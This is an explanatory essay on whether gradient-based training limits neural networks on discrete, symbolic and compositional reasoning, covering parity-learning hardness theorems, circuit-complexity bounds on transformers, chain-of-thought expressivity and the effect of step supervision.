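# Is gradient-based training of deep networks fundamentally limited on discrete, symbolic and compositional reasoning?

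## The question and the background it needs

Deep learning trains neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple numerical units, by adjusting the strengths of the connections between units. Nearly all large AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are trained by some form of gradient descent, which changes those strengths by small amounts. But the rules of arithmetic, logic and grammar are discrete, so a sum is either right or wrong, and one false step invalidates a proof. Since the 1980s critics have argued that this mismatch limits what networks can learn, however large they become. The best-known critics today are François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzle tests, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Defenders answer that larger networks keep passing tests that smaller ones failed, that models do much better when they write out intermediate steps,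 and that some now produce research mathematics.

### Training by small steps

A network with a single connection, which multiplies its input by a weight w, can be trained to triple numbers. The weight starts at 1. For the input 2, the network outputs 2 when the right answer is 6, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so increasing w would lower the error. Gradient descent subtracts a small fraction of the slope from the weight. If that fraction is 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28, the one after that to about 2.57, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

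A large language model has billions of weights, and the gradient is the list of all their slopes, but the step is the same. Computing the error over all the data before every step would be slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from one example or a small batch.

Gradient-based training needs a nonzero slope to change a weight. Suppose the unit instead outputs 1 when w times the input exceeds 5, and 0 otherwise. If the input is 2, the output is 0 when w is 1 and still 0 when w is 1.01, so the slope is zero and the weight doesn't change. Networks avoid this problem by producing probabilities, which vary smoothly with the weights. Even then, the task may still have no smooth path to its solution.

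A task is discrete if its inputs and answers take separate values with nothing in between. It is symbolic if its rule applies to symbols by their form, whatever they stand for. For example, we can infer q from "p" and "if p then q", for any p and q. A task is compositional if the answer for the whole depends on the answers for the parts and on how the parts fit together, as in (3 + 4) × 5. Long addition has all three properties.

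### Three arguments for a limit

One argument for a fundamental limit is that gradient descent makes progress only if a partly right network scores better than a wholly wrong one, and for some discrete targets it does not. The standard example is parity, the question of whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. If ten random bits matter and a network has found only nine of them, it answers correctly exactly half the time, the same as guessing. This observation underlies a theorem that parity is hard to learn by gradient descent.

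Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, built a version with graphs. They join 2n points into either one ring or two rings of n points each, mark two points, and ask whether a path connects them. Any set of fewer than n links looks statistically the same in both cases, so a network that has picked up on a smaller part of the input has learned nothing about the answer. Their smallest model, with 10 million weights, failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7. They conjecture that a transformer (the architecture of most language models) can efficiently learn to beat chance only if a small, fixed number of input symbols, together with the overall symbol counts, carries information about the answer. They proved this "only if" direction for a variant of the ring task, under technical assumptions. Both the conjecture and the proof concern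 models trained from scratch.

A different argument applies even when training does bring the error to zero, because many functions fit any finite set of examples. A network that has seen every sum of two three-digit numbers may have learned to add, or it may have stored a table. Both leave no error on the training data, so the slope is zero and training would not move the network from the table to the rule. The difference would appear only on four-digit numbers. Abbe and colleagues found something similar when they trained a transformer to answer questions about paths in random graphs with 24 points and 24 links. It passed 80% accuracy on new graphs after about 2,000 steps, but their tests indicated that it was guessing from shortcuts, such as how many links each marked point had.

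This argument applies to every learner with finite data, including people, because more than one function fits the data. To count against gradient descent in particular, it also needs the premise that gradient descent tends to learn the wrong function. That premise is an empirical claim about particular networks and tasks.

The oldest argument, from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), does not depend on training. They observed that any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, and they called this property systematicity. Someone who had memorised a huge phrase book would lack it, because a person can learn any page of a phrase book without the rest. They argued that speakers have it because sentences have parts. Someone who knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that "loves" is a verb that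 goes between noun phrases, can form both sentences. They then applied the argument to thought, concluding that the thought that John loves the girl must have the same parts as the thought that the girl loves John.

Fodor and Pylyshyn held that networks give no reason to expect this. One unit might stand for John as the lover and another for John as the one loved, with nothing in the design relating the two. A network could therefore handle both sentences or just one. They accepted that one can build a conventional symbolic machine out of network units. *Systematicity redux* presents a dilemma for anyone who offers networks as a theory of the mind. Either the network fails to explain systematicity, or it explains it by implementing a language of thought, in which case it is not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

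The second horn of the dilemma is not a problem for an engineer. If gradient descent produces a network that implements symbolic rules, it has succeeded at symbolic reasoning, whatever that means for psychology. The 1988 argument still matters for its prediction that networks without built-in symbolic structure will show gaps in ability that no competent speaker shows. Researchers have since tested this prediction with new combinations of familiar words, and have looked inside trained networks for the structure said to be missing.

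### Four ways to get a sum wrong

A model that gets a long addition wrong may have any of four faults, and people in the debate often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

A network may fail to compute a function because no setting of its weights computes it. This is a failure of representability. It does not depend on training, and a mathematical proof can establish it. Alternatively, suitable weights may exist, but training does not find them with a feasible amount of data and computation. This is a failure of learnability.

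Limits on what a network can represent are easy to confuse with limits on what training can find, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* when they compared the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of trained transformers. Predictions that a task would be hard held up much better than predictions that it would be easy. Predictions of easiness usually rest on weights that a theorist constructed by hand, and training may never reach those weights. Predictions of hardness could be right for the wrong reason. Several of the theories predict failure on parity because no weights can compute it in their simplified picture of a transformer. The trained transformers did fail, but they did not fit even their training examples, which Altabaa and colleagues interpret as an obstacle to optimisation rather than a limit on what the network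 could represent.

A third possibility is a failure of generalisation, where the model handles inputs that resemble its training data but fails on others. It may fail at systematic generalisation, which means handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training, or at length generalisation, which means handling problems longer than any in training. Altabaa and colleagues found that length generalisation depends heavily on the positional encoding, which marks where each symbol is in the input, and that different tasks need different encodings.

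Finally, the model may have learned the procedure but make mistakes while carrying it out. Execution reliability is how often it completes every step without error, and it falls quickly as the procedure gets longer. If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step completes a hundred-step procedure correctly 37% of the time, while one with 99.99% accuracy does so 99% of the time.

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) and the fullest recent statement of the critics' case, gives a harsher calculation. Each step multiplies the error it inherits by some factor L greater than 1, so after k steps the error can reach L to the power k times that of a single step. This fits a computation that uses continuous numbers throughout. It fits a model that writes down its steps much less well, because small errors disappear when the model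 writes a digit. A written 7 is the same however close the model came to writing 8. Wrong digits do get passed on, though a later check may catch them.

Gradient training cannot cause failures of representability, because if no weights compute a function, no method of choosing weights will help. It is the obvious possible cause of failures of learnability, but one should also ask whether any other method succeeds on the same data, since some targets may be out of reach for every efficient learner. Failures to generalise can come from gradient descent, which selects one function among those that fit the data, but also from the data, which determine which functions fit, and from the architecture, which makes some of those functions easier to reach. In execution, training determines how small the error per step becomes, while the length of the procedure and the software around the model affect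 how much that error matters.

### Functions that jump

Critics and defenders both appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to a 1989 paper by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White. The theorem says that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy. Yuan and colleagues object that symbolic functions are not continuous. When numbers are added, for example, the carry is 0 if a column sums to 9 or less and jumps to 1 at 10. A smooth network must either blur the jump or become extremely steep there.

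This is correct as a point about smooth curves. The sigmoid, a common S-shaped function, has a steepness k that training can raise. At a distance of 0.1 beyond the jump, where the right value is 1, the sigmoid gives 0.73 when k is 10 and 0.99995 when k is 100. At the jump, it gives 0.5 for every k. The region where the output is wrong narrows as k grows but never vanishes, which is a problem if inputs can fall anywhere on the line.

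Digits cannot. A column total s is a whole number, 9 and 10 lie a full unit apart, and what the network does in between is of no consequence. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them compute the carry exactly:

carry = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10)

This gives 0 for every total up to 9 and 1 for every total of 10 or more. More generally, some continuous function passes through any finite set of separate points, so the theorem covers any discrete function on inputs of a fixed length, provided the output is rounded.

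The theorem covers only a bounded region, whereas addition is defined for numbers of every length, so it does not guarantee that one network can add them all. It also sets no practical limit on the network's size. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already noted that networks can realise virtually any mapping, but that complicated ones mostly need very large numbers of units. Finally, the theorem shows only that a network with the right weights exists, and gradient descent may or may not find those weights.

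### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, which is called attention, and then transforms the result. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer input adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers. Each pass through the stack produces one token.

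Complexity theorists compare this with a circuit. The class TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. Each gate may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length, but the depth, or number of levels, must stay fixed.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the proofs that a single pass of a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC0 if the precision of its numbers grows only logarithmically with input length. The proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit, using threshold gates to compute averages. Each layer needs only a constant number of circuit levels, and the number of layers is constant, so the whole circuit has constant depth. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in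 *Ceiling of a Task*, stress that because the argument holds for any weights, it applies to every such transformer, however it was trained.

TC0 circuits can compute more than their constant depth might suggest, including parity and addition. In a sum, a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right generates one and every column in between passes it on. A circuit can check these conditions for all columns at once, so it doesn't need to work out the carries one by one from right to left. Yuan and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that fixed-depth transformers cannot add multi-digit numbers in one pass. They reason that information moves one position per layer, but attention can reach any earlier position in a single layer.

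One task that seems to lie outside TC0 is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of swaps. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of tracking to explain the boundary. The five-item problem is as hard as any in NC1, a class whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can track the cups through arbitrarily long lists in one pass.

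He and colleagues trained small transformers on a problem closely related to the cup problem, with lists of 8 to 128 moves. Models that wrote down the current arrangement after every move solved lists of all lengths, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those notes before the answer. Models trained to answer directly did well on short lists, but their accuracy dropped sharply on long ones. Adding layers increased the length at which this drop occurred.

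### What written steps add

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a thousand tokens take a thousand passes in sequence. The whole computation therefore gets deeper as the chain gets longer.

How much this adds depends on the number of steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by Merrill and Sabharwal, is the main source for the bounds that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer remains inside TC0. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, including the cups problem. If it grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length, transformers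 solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, the usual formal stand-in for "feasible to compute".

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all earlier moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote. Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that one can give a Turing machine more tape without altering the machine, whereas adding memory to a network produces a different network. A chain of thought gives the transformer more memory without changing the network, until it fills the model's context window.

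Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that more steps keep adding power. For any reasonable step budget r(n) that is at least the input length n, and any ε > 0, transformers given r(n)^(1 + ε) steps can solve problems that no transformer can solve with a number of steps proportional to r(n). This result doesn't depend on a conjecture. Showing that a chain of polynomial length is more powerful than no chain still does, because it remains open whether TC0 equals polynomial time.

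These results are again about representability. They show that some weights would make the model write the right steps, but not whether gradient descent finds those weights or what data it would need. Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes probably takes too much compute.

### What "fundamental" will mean

Critics use the word "fundamental" freely. *Limits of Deep Learning*, which combines proofs with tests on multiplication and logic puzzles, attributes the failures it reports to "fundamental barriers within current deep learning architectures". Yuan and colleagues conclude that such failures "arise from fundamental architectural properties, not merely from training or data deficiencies". Neither phrase specifies what would count as overcoming the barrier. A usable test is whether a limit persists despite more data, larger models,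 more computation and better training signals.

More computation includes a longer chain of thought. Better signals include step supervision, in which the model trains on correct intermediate steps as well as final answers; outcome reward, which is reinforcement learning based only on whether the final answer is correct; and a curriculum from easy problems to hard ones. The resources required must be feasible. A network could learn any function of 50 bits by seeing every possible input, but there are about 10^15 of them. A limit still counts if the only way to overcome it is to use exponential resources or to hand the discrete part of the work to a calculator.

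By this test the TC0 bound is not fundamental, because a chain of thought gets past it, even though no amount of training can lift it for a single pass. One trained network that succeeds at a task refutes a supposed limit on that task, but a failure leaves open the possibility that a larger model or a better training signal would have worked. Establishing a limit requires a theorem, which holds only for the kind of training it assumes.

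## Learning a hidden parity from answers alone

The best-known theorem of this kind is about parity. Someone chooses a secret subset of the d input bits. The learner sees random d-bit strings, each labeled by whether the secret bits contain an even or odd number of 1s, and has to predict the labels of new strings. If d is 4 and the secret bits are the first and third, 1011 is labeled even and 1001 is labeled odd.

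A small network can represent every such function. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, restate a folklore construction that computes the parity exactly using a single hidden layer with one more ReLU unit than there are secret bits. If training fails, the difficulty is therefore in learning the function, not in representing it.

### Why a near miss looks like a guess

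The parities of two different subsets of bits agree on exactly half of all inputs. With two bits, for example, the parity of the first bit alone is even, even, odd, odd over the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the parity of both bits is even, odd, odd, even. The two functions agree on 00 and 10 and disagree on 01 and 11, so either one predicts the other no better than chance. With three bits, the parity of bits 1 and 2 and the parity of bits 2 and 3 have bit 2 in common, so they agree exactly when bits 1 and 3 are equal, which happens for four of the eight inputs. In general, two parities agree when the bits that belong to only one of the two subsets contain an even number of ones, and this is true for half of the inputs whenever there is at least one such bit.

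The correlation of two functions is the average of their product over all inputs, with even written as +1 and odd as −1. Any two different parities have correlation 0, so the parity of nine of the ten secret bits predicts the answer no better than guessing.

### The gradient-variance theorem

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this observation into a bound on the gradient:

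Var(H, F, w) ≤ G(w)² / |H|

Here H is the set of candidate targets, |H| is its size, and w is the network's current weights. For each candidate h, F_h(w) is the average loss over all inputs if h is the true target. Var is the average squared distance between the gradient of F_h at w and the mean of these gradients over all candidates, so it measures how much the gradient depends on which function is the target. G(w)² is an upper bound on the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, so G limits how strongly the output responds to the weights on average. The theorem assumes that any two different candidates have correlation 0 and that the loss is the squared error or one of a family of common classification losses.

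For half the squared error, the gradient on an input x is (output − target) × g(x), where g(x) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. Averaged over inputs, this is the average of output × g(x) minus the average of target × g(x). Only the second term depends on the target, and for any single weight it is the correlation between h and one fixed function. The candidates are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes. By the same reasoning as Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of one fixed function with all the candidates add up to at most the average square of that function. The average squared correlation per candidate is therefore at most 1/|H| of that average square. Summing over all the weights gives the bound G²/|H|.

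With 30 bits there are 2^30 subsets, or about 1.07 billion. The square root of that is 32,768, so the part of the gradient that depends on the secret subset has a typical size of at most G/32,768. The rest of the gradient would be the same whichever subset was secret. With 60 bits, the bound falls to about a billionth of G. It holds for every architecture. A larger network may have a larger G, but G would have to grow exponentially with the number of bits, d, to compensate.

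In practice the learner can only estimate the average gradient from a batch of b examples, with an error of roughly G/√b. Reducing that error to G/32,768 would take a batch of about a billion examples, which is as many as there are different inputs.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than six times the width their construction needs for any parity of d bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d rose. At around d = 30, the networks did no better than chance in any reasonable time.

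Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, show that nearly flat regions of the loss can stop such a network from learning, even without local minima that are worse than the global one. They studied tree tensor networks, simplified models that combine signals by multiplication on the way up a tree and can compute every parity. In these models, every local minimum is also a global one, provided the weights are as small as the function they compute allows. But near a half-learned parity of n bits, moving a small distance ε lowers the loss by an amount of order ε^(n/2) at best. For 30 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is about 10^−15.

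### Solving for the subset instead

Another method, solving simultaneous equations as in school algebra, can find a hidden parity from the same data. Let v1, v2 and v3 each be 1 if the corresponding bit is in the secret subset and 0 if not. The example 110 with the label "odd" then means that v1 + v2 is odd. If 011 is also odd, v2 + v3 is odd, and if 111 is even, v1 + v2 + v3 is even. Subtracting the first equation from the third shows that v3 is 1. The second equation then gives v2 = 0, and the first gives v1 = 1, so the secret bits are the first and the third.

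This is Gaussian elimination modulo 2, which tracks only whether numbers are odd or even. For 30 bits there are 30 unknowns, so the method needs little more than 30 examples. Forty random examples determine the subset with a probability above 99.9%, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly. The examples therefore contain enough information to identify the subset, but gradient descent on the average loss fails to extract it.

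The theoretical explanation for this gap uses statistical query learners, which Michael Kearns introduced in a 1998 paper. Such a learner chooses a function of an input and its label, such as "1 if the third bit is on and the label is odd, otherwise 0", and receives only the average of that function over the data, to within some tolerance. Kearns proved that no learner of this kind can learn parities efficiently. Every entry of the full gradient is an average of a function of inputs and labels, so gradient descent with slightly inexact gradients is a statistical query learner and has the same limit. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it works with individual equations, which are lost in averaging.

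However, one wrong label can spoil the whole solution that elimination finds. If a small share of the labels is random, nobody knows an efficient method. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that most theorists believe the search is inherently slow even when few bits matter. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this difficulty. Gradient descent may therefore be no worse than other methods on noisy parities, despite its proven disadvantage on noiseless ones.

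### When only a few bits matter

The bound is weaker when there are fewer candidate subsets. Fifty bits have 2^50 subsets, about 10^15, but only 19,600 of them contain exactly three bits. If three bits matter, the target-dependent part of the gradient can be as large as G/140, since 140 is the square root of 19,600. A batch of about 20,000 examples would be enough to detect it.

Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks do learn such sparse parities. They tried 15 network designs on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four mattered, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, SGD with a suitable learning rate reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Small transformers learned too, though not reliably with batches below 16. The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), a power of the number of bits n with an exponent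 proportional to k, the number of bits that matter.

In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose sharply. Three findings do not fit a blind search that eventually got lucky. A blind search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, yet none of a million runs succeeded early. Runs with the same starting weights finished at similar times even when they trained on different examples. Wider networks should have sped up a blind search by making more guesses at once, but beyond a certain width they brought no further gain.

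A single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1 shows what happens instead. Suppose there are five bits, coded as +1 and −1, and the label is the product of the secret pair, bits 1 and 2. The unit is active when most bits are +1. The gradient for a bit's weight depends on the average of label × bit, counting inputs that leave the unit inactive as zero. For bit 1, label × bit is bit 1 × bit 2 × bit 1, which equals bit 2, and any single bit tends to match the majority. For bit 3, it is the product of three different bits, which is more weakly correlated with the majority. The averages are 3/16 for the secret bits and −1/16 for the others. With a loss that rewards agreement between output and label, each step therefore raises the weights of the secret bits and slightly lowers the rest.

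Barak and colleagues call the difference between these two averages a Fourier gap. With n bits, it shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. While accuracy is still flat, the weights of the secret bits are already diverging from the others. Barak and colleagues also proved that, for an idealised network, the error is at least 49% for almost all of training.

Gradient descent is close to the best that a statistical query learner can do here, since any such learner needs on the order of n^k queries. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) presents a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. It matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, using batches of about n^(k−1) examples. It is less certain whether ordinary networks could learn in fewer steps. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing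 Rationales* (2025), theorists conjecture that networks with symmetric random starting weights need at least about n^(k−1) steps, but have proved this only under particular assumptions, such as full gradients with added noise.

A wider network can learn a hidden parity from fewer examples. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, point out that a network needs only about k units to compute a known parity of k out of n bits, but many more to find an unknown one. In the simplest case they analyse, the number of functionally different units times the number of fresh examples must reach about n^(k−1) before the target shows up in the gradient at all. For three bits among 50, this product is about 2,500, ignoring constants and logarithms. Much of a large network may therefore be useful only during the search.

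All of these results depend on k being small. If 25 of the 50 bits matter, there are about 1.26 × 10^14 subsets to tell apart, and the gradient is again almost the same for all of them.

### Training on one example at a time

The strongest reply to the 2017 theorem is Abbe and Sandon's *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020). The theorem is about the gradient averaged over all inputs, but SGD can take one example at a time, and the gradient for a single example depends on that example's label as strongly as the network's design allows. The estimate of a billion examples per batch treated the difference between a batch and the average as noise, but a learner that can use individual examples learns from that difference.

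Abbe and Sandon proved that for any learning problem that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, there is a polynomial-size network that SGD trains to essentially the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps. The network's starting weights do not depend on the target, and the result still holds with a small amount of noise in the updates.

The proof builds a computer out of network parts. One part is a circuit whose weights never change during training, because its units always operate where their activation function is flat. Another is a memory that stores each bit as the sign of a weight. The circuit can open or close the path from each memory weight to the output. When the network gives a wrong answer, the gradient step multiplies the memory weights on open paths by −1, which flips their bits, and leaves those on closed paths unchanged.

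A correct answer produces no gradient, so the network can write to memory only when it is wrong. To learn a parity, it first checks whether each new input is a combination of inputs already in memory. If so, it computes the label from their stored labels. If not, it picks a label at random and outputs the opposite. When the output is wrong, the random label was right, and the gradient step stores it with the input. When the output is right, nothing changes and the example is lost. For 30-bit inputs, the memory needs 930 bits for the examples, plus a small counter, and fills up after training on about 60 examples. From then on, the network computes every label by Gaussian elimination.

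Full gradient descent cannot do this once there is a little noise. Abbe and Sandon proved that for a large enough number of bits n, no network of polynomial size learns parities from full gradients in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever its starting weights. For 500 bits that is about 10^15 steps. The noise can be exponentially small, so small that Gaussian elimination would still work if the noise were added to the labels. The proof also requires the learning rate and the size of the gradients to stay below 2^(n/10), since otherwise the designer could magnify the tiny signal.

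Their general theorem replaces the requirement of zero correlation with a quantity called cross-predictability. Draw two functions at random from the possible targets, square their correlation, and average over all such draws. Two random parities of n bits are identical with probability 2^−n and otherwise uncorrelated, so their cross-predictability is 2^−n. For subsets of three bits among 50 it is 1/19,600. With CP for the cross-predictability, m for the batch size and σ for the size of the noise, the bound is:

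accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) × (1/m + CP)^(1/4)

J is the total distance that the gradients would move the weights if the labels were coin flips. The proof compares training on the real labels with training on coin-flip labels. If the noise hides the difference between the two runs, the real run can do no better than the coin-flip run, which learns nothing. With large batches and a small CP, the last factor is close to zero and the accuracy is close to chance. With a batch of one, that factor is at least 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out.

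### Batch size and precision

The result for single examples is still relevant to large networks, even though they are trained on batches. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found that the batch size b matters only in relation to ρ, the size of the rounding error in the gradient. If b × ρ is below 1/8, SGD from a suitable start can imitate any method that learns from examples. If b × ρ² is large compared with the logarithm of the problem size, SGD can do no more than a statistical query learner. Their theorems do not cover the range between these two conditions.

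One example in a batch of b can change an average by up to 1/b. In a batch of 1,024, the share of examples that start with a 1 must be a multiple of 1/1,024, so an answer with an error below 1/2,048 gives the exact count. The learner can then ask about longer and longer starting strings, using a fresh batch each time, until only one example in the batch matches. Further questions in the same query give that example's next bits, so the learner recovers whole examples from averages alone. For a batch of 1,024, the theorem requires a rounding error below 1/8,192.

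Even gradient descent on the full data set can imitate any method in this way, if the precision is fine enough for the number of examples. The negative result for full gradients therefore depends on the noise or rounding as much as on the averaging. With a coarse precision of ρ = 1/256, batches of some multiple of 65,536 examples again limit SGD to what statistical query algorithms can learn. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues note that low precision is common in deep network training.

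### Ordinary starting weights

The universality result shows that gradient training can in principle learn parity and anything else that is efficiently learnable. It does little to predict what a normal network will learn, because in the construction people supply the learning algorithm and store it in the starting weights, and SGD only writes to memory. Shoshani and Shamir call the architecture and the starting weights "sufficiently contrived", and Abbe and Sandon believe that networks with random starting weights cannot learn parities in polynomial time. A small experiment by Abbe and Sandon is consistent with this. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images of a grid of 169 squares, each black or white at random, to report whether the number of black squares was even. The network fitted the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones, although 1,000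 examples are several times what Gaussian elimination needs.

That task has a fixed target, the parity of all the bits, and the statistical query theorem does not explain why it should be hard. Shoshani and Shamir point out that the theorem shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, which may differ between algorithms. It also assumes that an adversary chooses the errors in the answers. They proved a result without either limitation for one standard case, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian random initial weights. Gradient descent with random noise then needs a number of steps exponential in the number of secret bits, for every large enough parity, because the gradients are so small that the weights move almost at random. The proof uses a simplified loss, and its constants restrict it to parities of several hundred bits or more, whereas training already stalls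 in experiments at about 30 bits.

A modest change to the starting weights can determine whether a network learns the parity of all its input bits efficiently. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that a two-layer network learns it in a polynomial number of steps if the hidden weights start at random values of +1 or −1. If they start at Gaussian random values, the same procedure needs exponential time. With bits also coded as +1 and −1, each position where a weight and a bit disagree lowers the weighted sum by 2, so the sum gives the number of disagreements. Whether that number is even or odd determines the parity of the input, up to a sign that depends only on the weights. Each hidden unit's weighted sum therefore already contains the answer, and the output layer only has to learn to decode it. The method still works if the starting weights deviate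 from ±1 by about 1/d, where d is the number of bits, but fails if the deviations are large. Abbe and colleagues regard its success as a special case, and it does not extend to the parity of an unknown subset of half the bits.

### Which tasks the theorem reaches

The gradient-variance theorem applies when the target comes from a large, unstructured set, the gradients are averaged, and training uses only the final answers. Many tasks fall outside it, and Abbe and Sandon expect that labelling photographs is one of them, because the labels correlate with simple features. For example, the objects in a photograph are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights is likely to pick up some of these correlations by chance, which gives gradient descent something to improve.

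The limits on full gradient descent apply to some arithmetic tasks but not others. Abbe and Sandon describe a task in which the learner sees a column of numbers and one digit of their supposed sum, and must decide whether that digit is right. The meanings of the digits are scrambled, so 7 might stand for 2. Each scrambling gives a different target, and the whole set of targets has low cross-predictability, so the limits apply. A learner could still work out the code by solving equations, as with parity. In ordinary arithmetic 7 always means seven, so there is only one target and the theorem does not apply.

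Intermediate answers also make parity easier to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed networks k small images of lines that each sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the number of upward slopes. Networks trained only on this final answer learned far more slowly as k grew, and eventually not at all. Networks that were also given the slope of each line as a label learned much faster. They trained for 2,500 steps, while the others trained for 20,000. Computing the parity of a bit string can likewise be broken into small steps that each involve only two values.

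## Learning the steps, from demonstrations or from reward

The intermediate results that make a hidden parity easier to learn can come from someone who already knows them, or the model may have to find them itself.

### Seven easy targets instead of one

Suppose the answer depends on eight secret bits out of 16, and in one example their values are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. We split them into consecutive pairs and write 1 for a pair with an odd number of ones and 0 for a pair with an even number, which gives 1, 0, 0 and 1. Doing the same to these four results gives 1 and 1, and doing it once more gives 0, so the number of ones among the eight bits is even. Each of the seven written results depends on just two earlier values.

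A learner that sees only the last result has to find the right set of eight bits among 12,870, while one that sees all seven results can treat each as a separate target. For the first target, it has to find the right pair among the 120 that the 16 bits can form, and for the last, among the 231 that the 16 bits and the six earlier results can form. With 32 secret bits out of 64, there are 1.8 × 10^18 possible sets, but no step has more than 4,371 candidate pairs.

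*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) works out the gradient for a small transformer. Its attention takes a weighted average of the earlier values, coded as +1 and −1, and a fixed function turns this average into the output. The average of two values is +1 or −1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. The function maps +1 and −1 to +1, and 0 to −1, so the output is the product of the two values, which is their parity. Training only has to direct the attention to the right two positions.

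Training starts with equal attention on all 16 bits. Suppose the first pair is bits 1 and 4, so the label is bit 1 × bit 4. The gradient for the attention on each bit depends mainly on the average of label × that bit × the mean of all 16 bits. For bit 1, label × bit equals bit 4, which makes up a sixteenth of the mean, so the average is 1/16. The same holds for bit 4. For any other bit, label × bit is a product of three different bits, which is uncorrelated with the mean, so the average is 0. A gradient step therefore raises the attention on bits 1 and 4 and leaves the rest alone.

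If the label were the parity of all eight bits, multiplying it by bit 1 would leave the product of the other seven, and the signal for a cosine-shaped curve would be about 16,000 times weaker. With two-bit steps and d input bits, the useful part of the gradient is on the order of 1/d², and somewhat more than d² examples are enough to distinguish it from sampling noise.

### Proofs for supplied steps

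*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first theorem guaranteeing that step supervision makes such a target learnable. The theorem concerns a simple recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a state forward. The network has ReLU units and ordinary random starting weights, and SGD changes only the weights that update the state. It can learn the parity of an unknown half of the input bits to any desired accuracy, and the network size, number of examples and number of updates required are all polynomial in the number of bits. Unlike Abbe and Sandon's universality result, this theorem does not rely on starting weights that encode a learning algorithm.

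During training, the network receives the correct results of earlier steps, a practice called teacher forcing, so its mistakes on one step don't affect its training on later ones. At test time, it uses its own results instead. Wies and colleagues showed that the error rate of the final answer at test time is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. With 31 steps and an error rate of 0.1% each, the final error rate is at most 3.1%.

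The theorem requires each step to depend on a small, fixed number of earlier values, because the training required grows exponentially with that number. This restriction is mild, since any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has a polynomial-size circuit whose gates take only a few inputs each, and every gate's output can serve as a labeled step. Wies and colleagues conclude that a network can learn every such function efficiently with enough step supervision. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions can't be learned by any polynomial-time learner trained only on the answers, whether or not it uses gradients. Parity is unusual because Gaussian elimination can learn it without the steps.

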